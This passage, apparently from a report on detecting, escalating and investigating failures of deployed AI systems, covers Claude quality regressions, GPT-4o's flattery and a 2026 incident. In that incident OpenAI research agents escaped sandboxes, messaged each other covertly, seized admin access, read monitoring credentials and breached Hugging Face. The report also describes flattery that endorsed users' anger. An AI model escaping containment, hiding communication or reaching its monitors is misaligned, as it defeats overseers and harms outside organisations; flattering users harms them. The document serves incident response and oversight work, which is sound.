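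A test that looks for a decline from a baseline doesn't work if the baseline is bad. The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed poorly at some hospitals from the start, so there was no decline to detect. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a conversation, before a detector could have established a normal baseline.

### How Claude got worse in 2025

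Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail a silent failure in a deployed product. The faults were in the software that serves Claude to users, and the model had not changed.

On 5 August 2025, an error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs, both in how the system picks each next piece of text. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Users sent to a wrong server tended to stay there, so some were affected much more than average.

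Users noticed the malfunctions first. In early August some complained that Claude's answers had got worse, but Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints from normal feedback. After 25 August there were clearer signs, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English reply, or obvious syntax errors in code. The company opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, because the complaints had become more frequent and persisted. It deployed a fix for the routing on 4 September and rolled back the other changes between 2 and 12 September. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

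Anthropic had several safeguards that might have caught the faults earlier. It runs benchmarks and safety tests, has its engineers try the model, and releases changes to a small group first. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake and can still pass. The results were also noisy, which made a small drop hard to see. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

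Misrouted requests were common enough to turn up in a modest sample. By the rule of three, a random sample of about 375 Sonnet 4 requests in early August would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. But someone reading the sample would have seen one slightly poor answer among hundreds, with no reason to suspect the server. Comparing average quality between groups of servers would probably have revealed more. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems, and it has added a test for unexpected characters.

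Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case, in which three changes in March and April 2026 made the programming tool worse for some users. To save time, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of thinking the model does. A bug then deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Finally, a new instruction to keep answers short harmed its coding.

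Users again noticed the problems before Anthropic could reproduce them. The memory bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The instruction about short answers had shown no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them. All three problems were in the product around the model, so continuous tests of the servers, the remedy from 2025, might well have missed them. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

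### Complaints and discoveries by outsiders

Complaints eventually revealed the faults in Claude, but they are a slow and uneven way to detect malfunctions. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Others never report a problem because it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described a channel for reports. The other five may have one that their frameworks don't mention.

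People can also complain only about what they can see. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program sees only their own rejection, which may have been fair. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that organisations have to analyse individual reports together, because some problems, such as a higher error rate for one group, appear only in the totals. It cites VAERS, the US system for collecting reports of health problems after vaccination, where the concern is a pattern across reports rather than any single report. Anthropic received many complaints in August 2025 but, by its own account, lacked a clear way to connect them to its recent changes.

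Outsiders sometimes find malfunctions that nobody inside the responsible organization was looking for. University researchers showed how poorly Epic's sepsis model performed, and Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agent before OpenAI had publicly said anything. But outsiders seldom know that an AI system is involved, as with the false murder tip in Philadelphia. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so an event that no journalist reports may never enter the public record.

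### Harm that is spread thinly

Some harms never produce an event that could set off an alarm. If a chatbot makes many lonely people slightly more dependent on it, there is no moment when the failure starts and perhaps no single conversation that a reviewer would call serious. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. They designed an eight-part procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested it on ten real cases. It worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. Psychological harm from chatbots was harder because each interaction fell below the threshold, and the procedure caught it only after they grouped many interactions.

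Gomez and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. At that scale, an alarm that goes off whenever somebody may be suffering harm would be on permanently, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. But if only a single severe event could trigger the alarm, it might never go off.

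Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance. Payment firms expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. AI developers would first agree on categories of harm, then continuously measure how often each occurs. They would report when a rate jumped above its baseline, kept rising for a set period or crossed a fixed limit.

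This would make changes easier to detect, and the cumulative-sum test is well suited to it. At ChatGPT's scale, chance would hardly matter, since a weekly count of 500,000 varies randomly by well under 1%. A change in the measuring tool is a bigger worry. If a developer retrained the classifier that detects signs of psychosis, the count could move by much more than 1% overnight while the users stayed the same. Fraud is easier to measure because customers tend to notice missing money. The count also can't show what the chatbot caused, because some users would have had these symptoms anyway.

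A baseline also treats the present situation as normal. If half a million people a week show signs of a crisis when measurement begins, an alarm that detects changes won't go off as long as the number holds steady. A fixed limit avoids this, but somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable, and Gomez and colleagues don't propose a figure. They do acknowledge that the necessary data mostly don't exist yet. Developers have published one-off studies, not continuous measurements, and the studies count different things. OpenAI's figure concerns mental health, while a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations looked for "disempowerment potential". If developers start continuous measurement before they agree on categories, each will in effect set its own baseline.

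### What logging costs in privacy

Most of these methods depend on storing or reading what people type, and people now type very private things into AI systems, including therapy apps. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Removing names only partly protects people, because the times and details of their activity can be enough to identify them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can recover sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

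Anthropic's internal privacy rules made the faults in Claude harder to identify and reproduce. The rules limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't sent in as feedback. The company doesn't say how much time it lost, and it also cites noisy tests and confusing symptoms, so the case is weak evidence that freer access would have caught the faults much sooner.

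To have a good chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, staff have to read a sample of about 30,000 conversations, nearly all of which contain nothing wrong. With automatic screening, staff in the earlier example read only about 1,000 of a million daily uses, although software still processes all of them. Summaries that combine many conversations expose even less, but they don't show engineers the exact request that triggered a bug. For ordinary chat, a reasonable compromise is to screen everything automatically, delete logs quickly, and let staff read only flagged conversations and those that users choose to send.

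Privacy is a poor reason to keep sparse logs when a developer is testing an agent, because such tests usually involve little of the public's data. An investigator will later want a full record of what the agent did.

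## Judging severity, escalating and stopping the system

After an alert, someone has to decide whether the system can keep running. Escalation means reporting an event to people with the authority to stop the system, inform outsiders or call in investigators. Escalation can fail even when detection works. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received a correct alert about agents in a security test, investigated it and let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents in the same test broke into Hugging Face.

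### From an alert to a decision

The person on duty first checks the alert against an independent source, such as the system's logs or whoever runs the job, to find out whether the event happened and whether anyone authorised it. Authorisation is easy to forget. If staff trace strange network traffic to one of the company's own tests, they still need to check whether the test was supposed to produce it.

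An AI system can sometimes be stopped before anyone confirms a problem. OpenAI offers developers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can halt a conversation when it finds a possible problem. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means that somebody should review the agent's actions, but it doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed. The monitor can flag legitimate work. Stopping before confirming is sensible for a single conversation, because a mistaken halt delays one user by a few minutes.

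The next step is to score the event's severity. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set criteria and a scoring method for control incidents and near misses before any occur. They say severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. They leave severity scores to future work, so for now each organisation has to develop its own. The table shows one workable set of factors.

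| Factor | Question for the person on duty | Rate it high when |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | What has the system already damaged? | Someone is hurt, data is gone or a service is down |
| Possible harm | What could it do with its present access? | It can reach live data, money, machinery or passwords |
| Spread | How many copies, users or sites does the fault affect? | Every copy has the same fault |
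| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the damage? | Backups are missing, or nobody has tested them |
| Outsiders | Has it touched anyone who doesn't use it? | It has reached another organisation's systems or data |

Averaging the five ratings is a poor way to combine them because it can make a dangerous event look minor. Suppose staff rate each factor from 0 to 3, and a coding agent that can reach a live database and all its backups has just issued an odd command. Nothing is damaged yet, so actual harm, spread and outsiders all get 0, while possible harm and reversibility get 3. The average is only 1.2. The agent at PocketOS would have scored about the same a minute before it deleted the company's database. If staff use the highest rating instead, the event scores 3 and they alert someone. But many harmless events will also score 3, so the highest rating is better suited to deciding whether to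 call an engineer than whether to call the chief executive.

Missing information causes a similar problem. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a US government tool for scoring cyber incidents, scores several categories and counts any the user leaves blank as zero. US-CERT warns that the score is inaccurate until the user has filled in all of them. In the first hour of an AI malfunction, staff may not know how far the fault has spread or whether it has reached outsiders, so a half-finished form would make the event look milder than it is. Staff should probably rate an unknown factor as high until someone has checked it.

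The alert then has to reach a named person, because everyone who reads a shared channel can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. That person needs a working way to stop the system, and either the authority to use it or a direct line to someone who has that authority. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend building ways to block or terminate agents quickly, writing a policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, and running drills. The policy should also set a default action for when nobody answers, because otherwise a dangerous system keeps running until someone does.

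### What it costs to stop, and what it costs to wait

Stopping a healthy system wastes money and sometimes hurts people, and so does leaving a faulty one running. A simple calculation helps to compare the two. Let C be the cost of pausing the system while staff investigate, L the damage a real malfunction would do in that time, and p the chance that the alert is real. Waiting costs p × L on average, so a pause is worthwhile when

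p > C / L

Better screening of alerts makes it reasonable to stop a system sooner. Suppose a day's pause in a test costs a developer $50,000 in idle computers and late results, while a break-in at another company would cost $5 million. The developer should pause whenever the chance of a real malfunction is above 1%. In the screening example in the previous section, just under 1% of the alerts from the first check were real, so it wouldn't quite be worth pausing for each one. After the second check the share was about 14%, which would clearly justify a pause.

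L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Outsiders may also bear much of L, whereas the operator bears nearly all of C, so an operator that counts only its own losses will wait too long.

Staff also have choices between a full stop and carrying on as before.

| Option | What staff do | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halt the system and keep its data for investigators | Nobody knows the cause and few people depend on the system | Users lose the service, and some copies may be hard to find |
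| Restrict | Remove some access or permissions | The harmful action needs one particular kind of access | The system may find another way to do the same thing |
| Roll back | Return to the last version that worked | The trouble began with an update | It doesn't undo harm that has already happened |
| Switch to manual | Have people do the work | People depend on the service every hour | It needs trained staff who are free to take over |

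A hospital whose agent has started cancelling drug orders can't just pause it at night, because patients might miss their doses. The hospital would have to switch to manual ordering, which works only if enough night staff are on duty and still know how to do it. It needs to prepare this fallback long before the first alert.

A pause is much easier when few people use the system. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (thezvi, July 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not caught. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. OpenAI attributed this outcome to the limited, monitored use.

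### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: May to early July

OpenAI was much slower to stop another of its research models in the same period. Between May and July, agents repeatedly escaped the isolated environments meant to contain them and reached outside systems. This all happened during training and testing, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Most of the chronology comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, so the main source is the company responsible for the agents. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked the report's key findings.

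On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a message asking other agents for a missing file, although the agents were supposed to be working separately. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging such messages, along with cases of unauthorized internet access. This is the first time anyone is known to have noticed the problem.

The team didn't know of any damage, but it knew that agents were using the internet without permission, so nobody could rule out contact with outsiders. Agents did write to Hugging Face's platform on 26 May, using other people's leaked credentials. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July breach. A rule that treats possible contact with outsiders as serious would have required the team to page the security staff and pause the runs until someone had worked out where the agents had been. This may have been OpenAI's largest failure of escalation,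 because the people who led its incident response in early July still didn't know what the team had seen.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

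The responders had confirmed the alert, found its source and learned that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended. They don't seem to have known that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service the day before. They may have let the test run because it was meant to show how well the models could hack, so traffic that looked like hacking seemed normal. But agents with strong hacking skills were outside their assigned area, which should rate as high potential harm under almost any severity scheme. Stopping one test would also have done little harm compared with what followed. A severity rule would have required a pause, or at least a decision by someone more senior than the staff on call.

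Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked the internal service offline. A monitor raised an alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They shut it down that day, preserved its data and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI also reported a security flaw to the company that makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July.

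OpenAI had therefore briefly stopped the system, then restricted it and restarted it. By the early hours of 8 July (UTC), agents had regained internet access through a different weakness. The restrictions addressed the route the responders had found, but not the agents' tendency to look for others.

The leaders of the July response didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although an internal team had seen the messages in May and the on-call staff had identified them in June. A useful severity rule would have made the responders look up earlier alerts from the same test before they restarted it, because three related warnings in six weeks are much more alarming than one outage. NIST, NSA and CISA have since made it a key practice to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Under that practice, OpenAI would have needed evidence that the agents could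 no longer get out, a higher standard than evidence that it had fixed the known flaw.

### The breach and Hugging Face's response

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and keys for several of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. About 700 agents took part, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an independent inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

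OpenAI has not described any alert on its side during those three days. Staff can't apply a severity rule until they know of a problem to score. OpenAI already had programs that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own. The company uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security data, and a combination of those signals revealed the break-in. Its staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials.

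To judge how serious the intrusion was, Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what the intruder had touched. Its staff first sent the logs to leading commercial models hosted by other companies. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on Hugging Face's own machines, which kept the stolen credentials inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

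Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. The filters on hosted models hindered a victim when it most needed to know how serious the attack was, though the company doesn't regard the episode as an argument against safety measures on those models. An organisation that relies on a single hosted model for incident response should find out in advance whether that model will process an attack log.

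Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI had all the internal records of what its agents had done, but nobody there had connected them with the disclosure.

### How OpenAI stopped the agents

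The connection was discovered through separate events. Some of the agents had attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity. OpenAI did not yet have any sign of a link with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

| Time (UTC) | Time since alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | 0 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
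| 14:43 | 2 hours 40 minutes | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
| 16:48 | 4 hours 45 minutes | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | 12 hours 52 minutes | Responders delete the administrator account |

The agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's systems while the alert was open. They also read secrets that included credentials for the company's monitoring tool. That alone would justify the highest severity rating, because an agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the next alert. The responders may well not have known at the time that the agents had read them, which is another reason to rate unknowns as high severity.

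On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

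Stopping the agents completely took much longer than the first shutdown. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by the end of the day OpenAI had blocked anyone from starting the test again. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. On 29 July, ten days after the first alert, staff found and shut down one more version that was still running. A company can't be sure it has stopped its models unless it has a complete list of where they are running.

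The public learned about the earlier warnings only later. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not explained how failures in its internal controls might have allowed the incident. The 27 June decision became public on 26 August.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the breach itself began on a Saturday. OpenAI hasn't blamed weekend staffing for any of its decisions. But agents also run at weekends, so a company that relies on a few on-call staff then should expect them to have to make some of its most important decisions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

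### OpenAI's revised escalation rules

OpenAI published two documents about the incident on 26 August, and they differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. Its technical report concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they should have and names weak escalation of early warnings as one of the causes.

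Part of the difficulty was that the warnings didn't fit an existing category. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later also saw a problem with how the models behaved when they faced hard tasks. This classification matters because it affects who is asked to respond. A security engineer who finds a compromised server will fix the vulnerability and restore the service, whereas a specialist in model behaviour would probably ask why the agents broke in.

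OpenAI's main change is to make pausing the default response to a severe alert. In June the test kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. Monitors that read the models' reasoning now notify security and research staff, with a target of doing so within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

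In August, OpenAI was still working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page, and on tools to let responders halt every run of a given type at once. It was also defining severity levels for misbehaviour, each with a set response, and writing rules on which teams must take part and who may stop or restart a run. By late October, alerts passed through four automated layers before people responded, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

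These changes don't directly deal with an employee who notices something strange and tells the wrong person or nobody, which is roughly what happened in late May. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The same month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company tracks and investigates such cases.

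The 30-minute rule would probably have helped on 19 July. If the alert had paged someone at 12:03, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and unusual account activity may not have counted as one.

It's harder to say whether the rule would have led to a pause on 27 June. The staff knew the alert was real, so a strict reading of the rule would have required one. But they had an explanation for the alert, and under pressure people can easily treat an explained alert as a false one. The rule would be stronger if it explicitly counted an alert as false only when the activity didn't happen or somebody had authorised it.

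OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after improving its monitors during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. The monitors might do less well on a new kind of malfunction.

Paging staff earlier also wouldn't have guaranteed an earlier stop. They had a real alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and decided to carry on. The estimate is therefore about detection, and OpenAI's record suggests that its decisions after detection were at least as big a problem.

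The delay was very expensive for OpenAI. After the breach, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August, and the company described the cost and delay to its research as significant. Pausing one test on 27 June would have cost far less. Nobody could have known that for certain on the day, but comparing C and L would still have favored a pause, because the agents were already outside their assigned area and were good at breaking into things.

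### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, is an example of escalation going wrong in a deployed product. According to OpenAI's own review, published in May 2025, automated tests looked good before the release, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the testers had no measurements to support their concern.

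The company's decision-makers knew about the testers' concerns, unlike the leaders at OpenAI who were unaware of the agents' messages in July 2026. The decision-makers weighed the concerns against the good results and chose to release the update, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they wrote. The model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

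OpenAI sensibly started with new instructions, which were quick to put in place and limited the harm while engineers prepared the slower rollback. It fully reversed the update four or five days after release, which is fairly quick for a silent failure. Later that year, Anthropic took more than a month to fix the faults that made Claude worse. OpenAI had an advantage, though, because the flattery was obvious to users and began with a known update.

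OpenAI made its mistake before the release, when it could have delayed the update by a week with very little harm, since ChatGPT's users already had a working model. A fault in the update would reach a huge number of people within a day, and a rollback could not undo the advice they had received. With C so small and L so large, even a modest chance that the testers were right would have justified holding the update back.

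The people who had this vague feeling were employed to notice odd behaviour, and the formal tests couldn't have contradicted them because none measured flattery. Such a feeling is still weak evidence, and a company that halted a release over every one would rarely release anything. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

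## Preserving evidence and finding the technical cause

A rollback or rebuild can stop a malfunction but also erase the evidence of its cause. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example finds that its agent has cancelled 340 drug orders. An engineer restarts the agent, which clears the text it was working from, and installs the newest version of the model. The engineer then restores the orders from a backup, which overwrites the database as the agent left it, and replaces the agent's passwords without recording what the old ones allowed. Patients get their medicines, which is the right priority, but nobody can now find out why the agent cancelled the orders, so it may do the same again.

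The hospital could have protected both its patients and the evidence by first pausing the agent and cutting off its access. This stops the harm and leaves nearly all the records intact. Before rebuilding, staff can copy the records to a place the agent can't write to. If the orders can't wait, nurses can work from a printout of the backup while the engineer makes the copy.

| What to save | Why an investigator needs it |
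|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and the software around it, with recent changes | To see whether the trouble began with an update, and to rerun the same system |
| The standing instructions, the user's request and everything else the model read | A bad action may be a reasonable response to a bad input |
| Tool calls, with the replies and error messages | To see what the agent did and what information it got back |
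| Permissions, and how the agent obtained them | To explain why the action was possible at all |
| Random seeds where they exist, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies | To make a rerun resemble the original |
| Monitoring output, including alerts nobody acted on | To establish when somebody could have known |
| Staff decisions, with times and reasons | To tell a technical fault from a gap in procedure |

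The last item is easy to forget because no machine records it. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to preserve their records of approvals, escalation routes and design changes made after release, because the cause may lie in how people managed the system.

In one experiment, missing records made a language model worse at locating the cause of AI system failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that did web research or software repairs. They asked the model to name the component at fault and the step at which failure became inevitable. With complete records, it named the right step in 30% of cases. That fell to 23% without the system's configuration and design documents, to 19% without the inputs each component had read, and to 17% without either. When the model had complete records and could also rerun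 the system to test possible causes, it named the right step in 33% of cases.

### How long to keep logs

The inputs were the most useful records in that experiment, but they also contain the most private material. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for a limited period by default, and for longer when an investigation begins. The default period would be longer for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases through a user's accounts. In 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some customers to store nothing.

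A 30-day retention limit is shorter than some detection delays in this field. Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover that its model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The model sent the tip during a test, where the customer policy might not apply, but a 30-day limit would have erased the record long before anyone looked for it.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets a longer minimum period for keeping logs from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Where the rules apply, the developer and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. After a serious incident, the developer must investigate, and it must inform the authorities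 before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The Act is much less specific about what the logs should contain. They must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act specifies entries only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. A developer could probably comply without recording the inputs an investigator would most want. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk in the first place.

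US guidance on this subject is still limited. NIST, NSA and CISA made collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence one of their ten key practices, but a month later NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed evidence collection among the areas for future work.

### Sorting the possible causes

Once the records are preserved, investigators need a method that keeps them from settling on the first plausible explanation. Ezell and colleagues adapted one for AI agents from the study of human error. Aviation investigators, for example, trace an accident from a pilot's slip back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's practices. Their method for AI agents divides causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

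System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, training method, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as a vague request, a tool that is down or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

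System and contextual factors usually lead to a cognitive error, which comes just before the harm. An investigator who stops at "the agent misunderstood" therefore misses the factors that led to the misunderstanding.

In the hospital case, suppose the agent's nightly job is to cancel the drug orders of patients who have gone home. It fetches a list of current patients from the hospital's register and cancels the orders of anyone who isn't on it. The investigators begin with the timeline. At 02:10 the agent requested the list and received an empty one, and at 02:11 it began cancelling orders. The register's log shows that it was down for maintenance from 02:00 to 02:30. The investigators then write down possible causes of each type and check each against a record.

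| Possible cause | Type | Record to check | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent update changed the agent | System | Change log and saved versions | No changes for six weeks |
| The instructions don't cover missing data | System | Standing instructions | No mention of an empty list |
| The software allows mass cancellations | System | Permissions and scaffolding code | No limit and no approval step |
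| A member of staff or an intruder ordered it | Contextual | Requests and everything the agent read | Only the usual nightly request |
| The register gave a wrong answer | Contextual | Tool replies and the register's log | An empty list instead of an error message |
| The agent misread the list | Cognitive | Written reasoning and actions | It concluded that every patient had gone home |

Only the fourth row distinguishes a malfunction from misuse or an attack, and it depends entirely on saved inputs.

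A fault tree shows how the findings fit together. It starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. An "AND" in the tree means that everything on the branches below it had to be true at once.

```
340 valid drug orders cancelled
└─ AND
   ├─ The agent treated every order as out of date
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ The agent received an empty patient list
   │     │  └─ AND
   │     │     ├─ The register was down for maintenance
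   │     │     └─ The lookup tool returned an empty list, not an error
   │     └─ The agent accepted the empty list as correct
   └─ Nothing stopped the cancellations
      └─ AND
         ├─ The agent could cancel orders without approval
         └─ The software set no limit on their number
```

A tree for preventing future failures would also have "OR" branches, because a network fault could produce an empty list just as maintenance did.

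This tree has five conditions at the ends of its branches, and the incident would not have happened without any one of them. All five are root causes in that sense, so it's a little misleading to look for a single one. The hospital can choose which to remove. A limit of 20 cancellations a night is easy to add, and an engineer can confirm in a few minutes that it works. Getting the agent to treat an empty list as a possible error is also worthwhile, but much harder to confirm, because the agent doesn't make the mistake every time.

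### Reproducing a failure that comes and goes

Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same agent can respond to the same situation in different ways. If the system uses a random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, saving it helps investigators reproduce a failure. Some hosted models don't offer a seed, and output can vary even with a fixed one because servers may group and process requests differently between runs.

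Suppose the hospital's engineers replay the night in an isolated copy of the system, with the register down, and the agent has a 2% chance of cancelling the orders in each replay. Otherwise it retries the lookup or asks for help. By the same calculation as for sampled conversations, the engineers need 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, since 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. An engineer who stops after 20 replays has about a two in three chance of missing the failure, and might conclude that the agent wasn't at fault.

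A failure this rare can still matter a great deal to the supplier. If the register goes down one night a month, one hospital would have this accident about once every four years. Two hundred hospitals using the same agent would together have about four accidents a month.

Confirming a repair is harder than reproducing the failure. If the engineers change the agent and then see 149 clean replays, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 2%, the rate before the change. A repair that halved the rate to 1% would produce 149 clean replays 22% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, they would need about 1,500 clean replays.

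Good records can reduce the number of replays needed to reproduce a failure. Suppose the agent skips the second lookup in 10% of replays and cancels the orders in a fifth of those. If the engineers saved the agent's full context at each step, they can start every replay just after it skipped the lookup. The failure then appears in 20% of replays, and 14 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The engineers should still test the final repair on the whole task, because a change to the instructions might also affect how often the agent skips the lookup.

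In a replay, the tools also have to respond as they did that night. Engineers can use saved responses only as long as the agent makes the same requests. If it makes a different request, they need a working copy of the tool, which is one reason to save the tool's version and state too.

### Automatic failure attribution

Dividing a task among several agents makes a system's logs slow to read, even when they are complete. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts examined 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and labelled the agent and the step responsible for each. Together they spent about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

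In the resulting dataset, Who&When, the decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers asked language models to find this error by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the error and 14.2% for naming the step.

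Accuracy has since improved a lot. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best step accuracy to date on this dataset. Its method, EMFA, starts from the wrong final answer and traces where each piece of information came from. It looks for errors that spread from step to step and for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then selects up to four suspected errors and asks a model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

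| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
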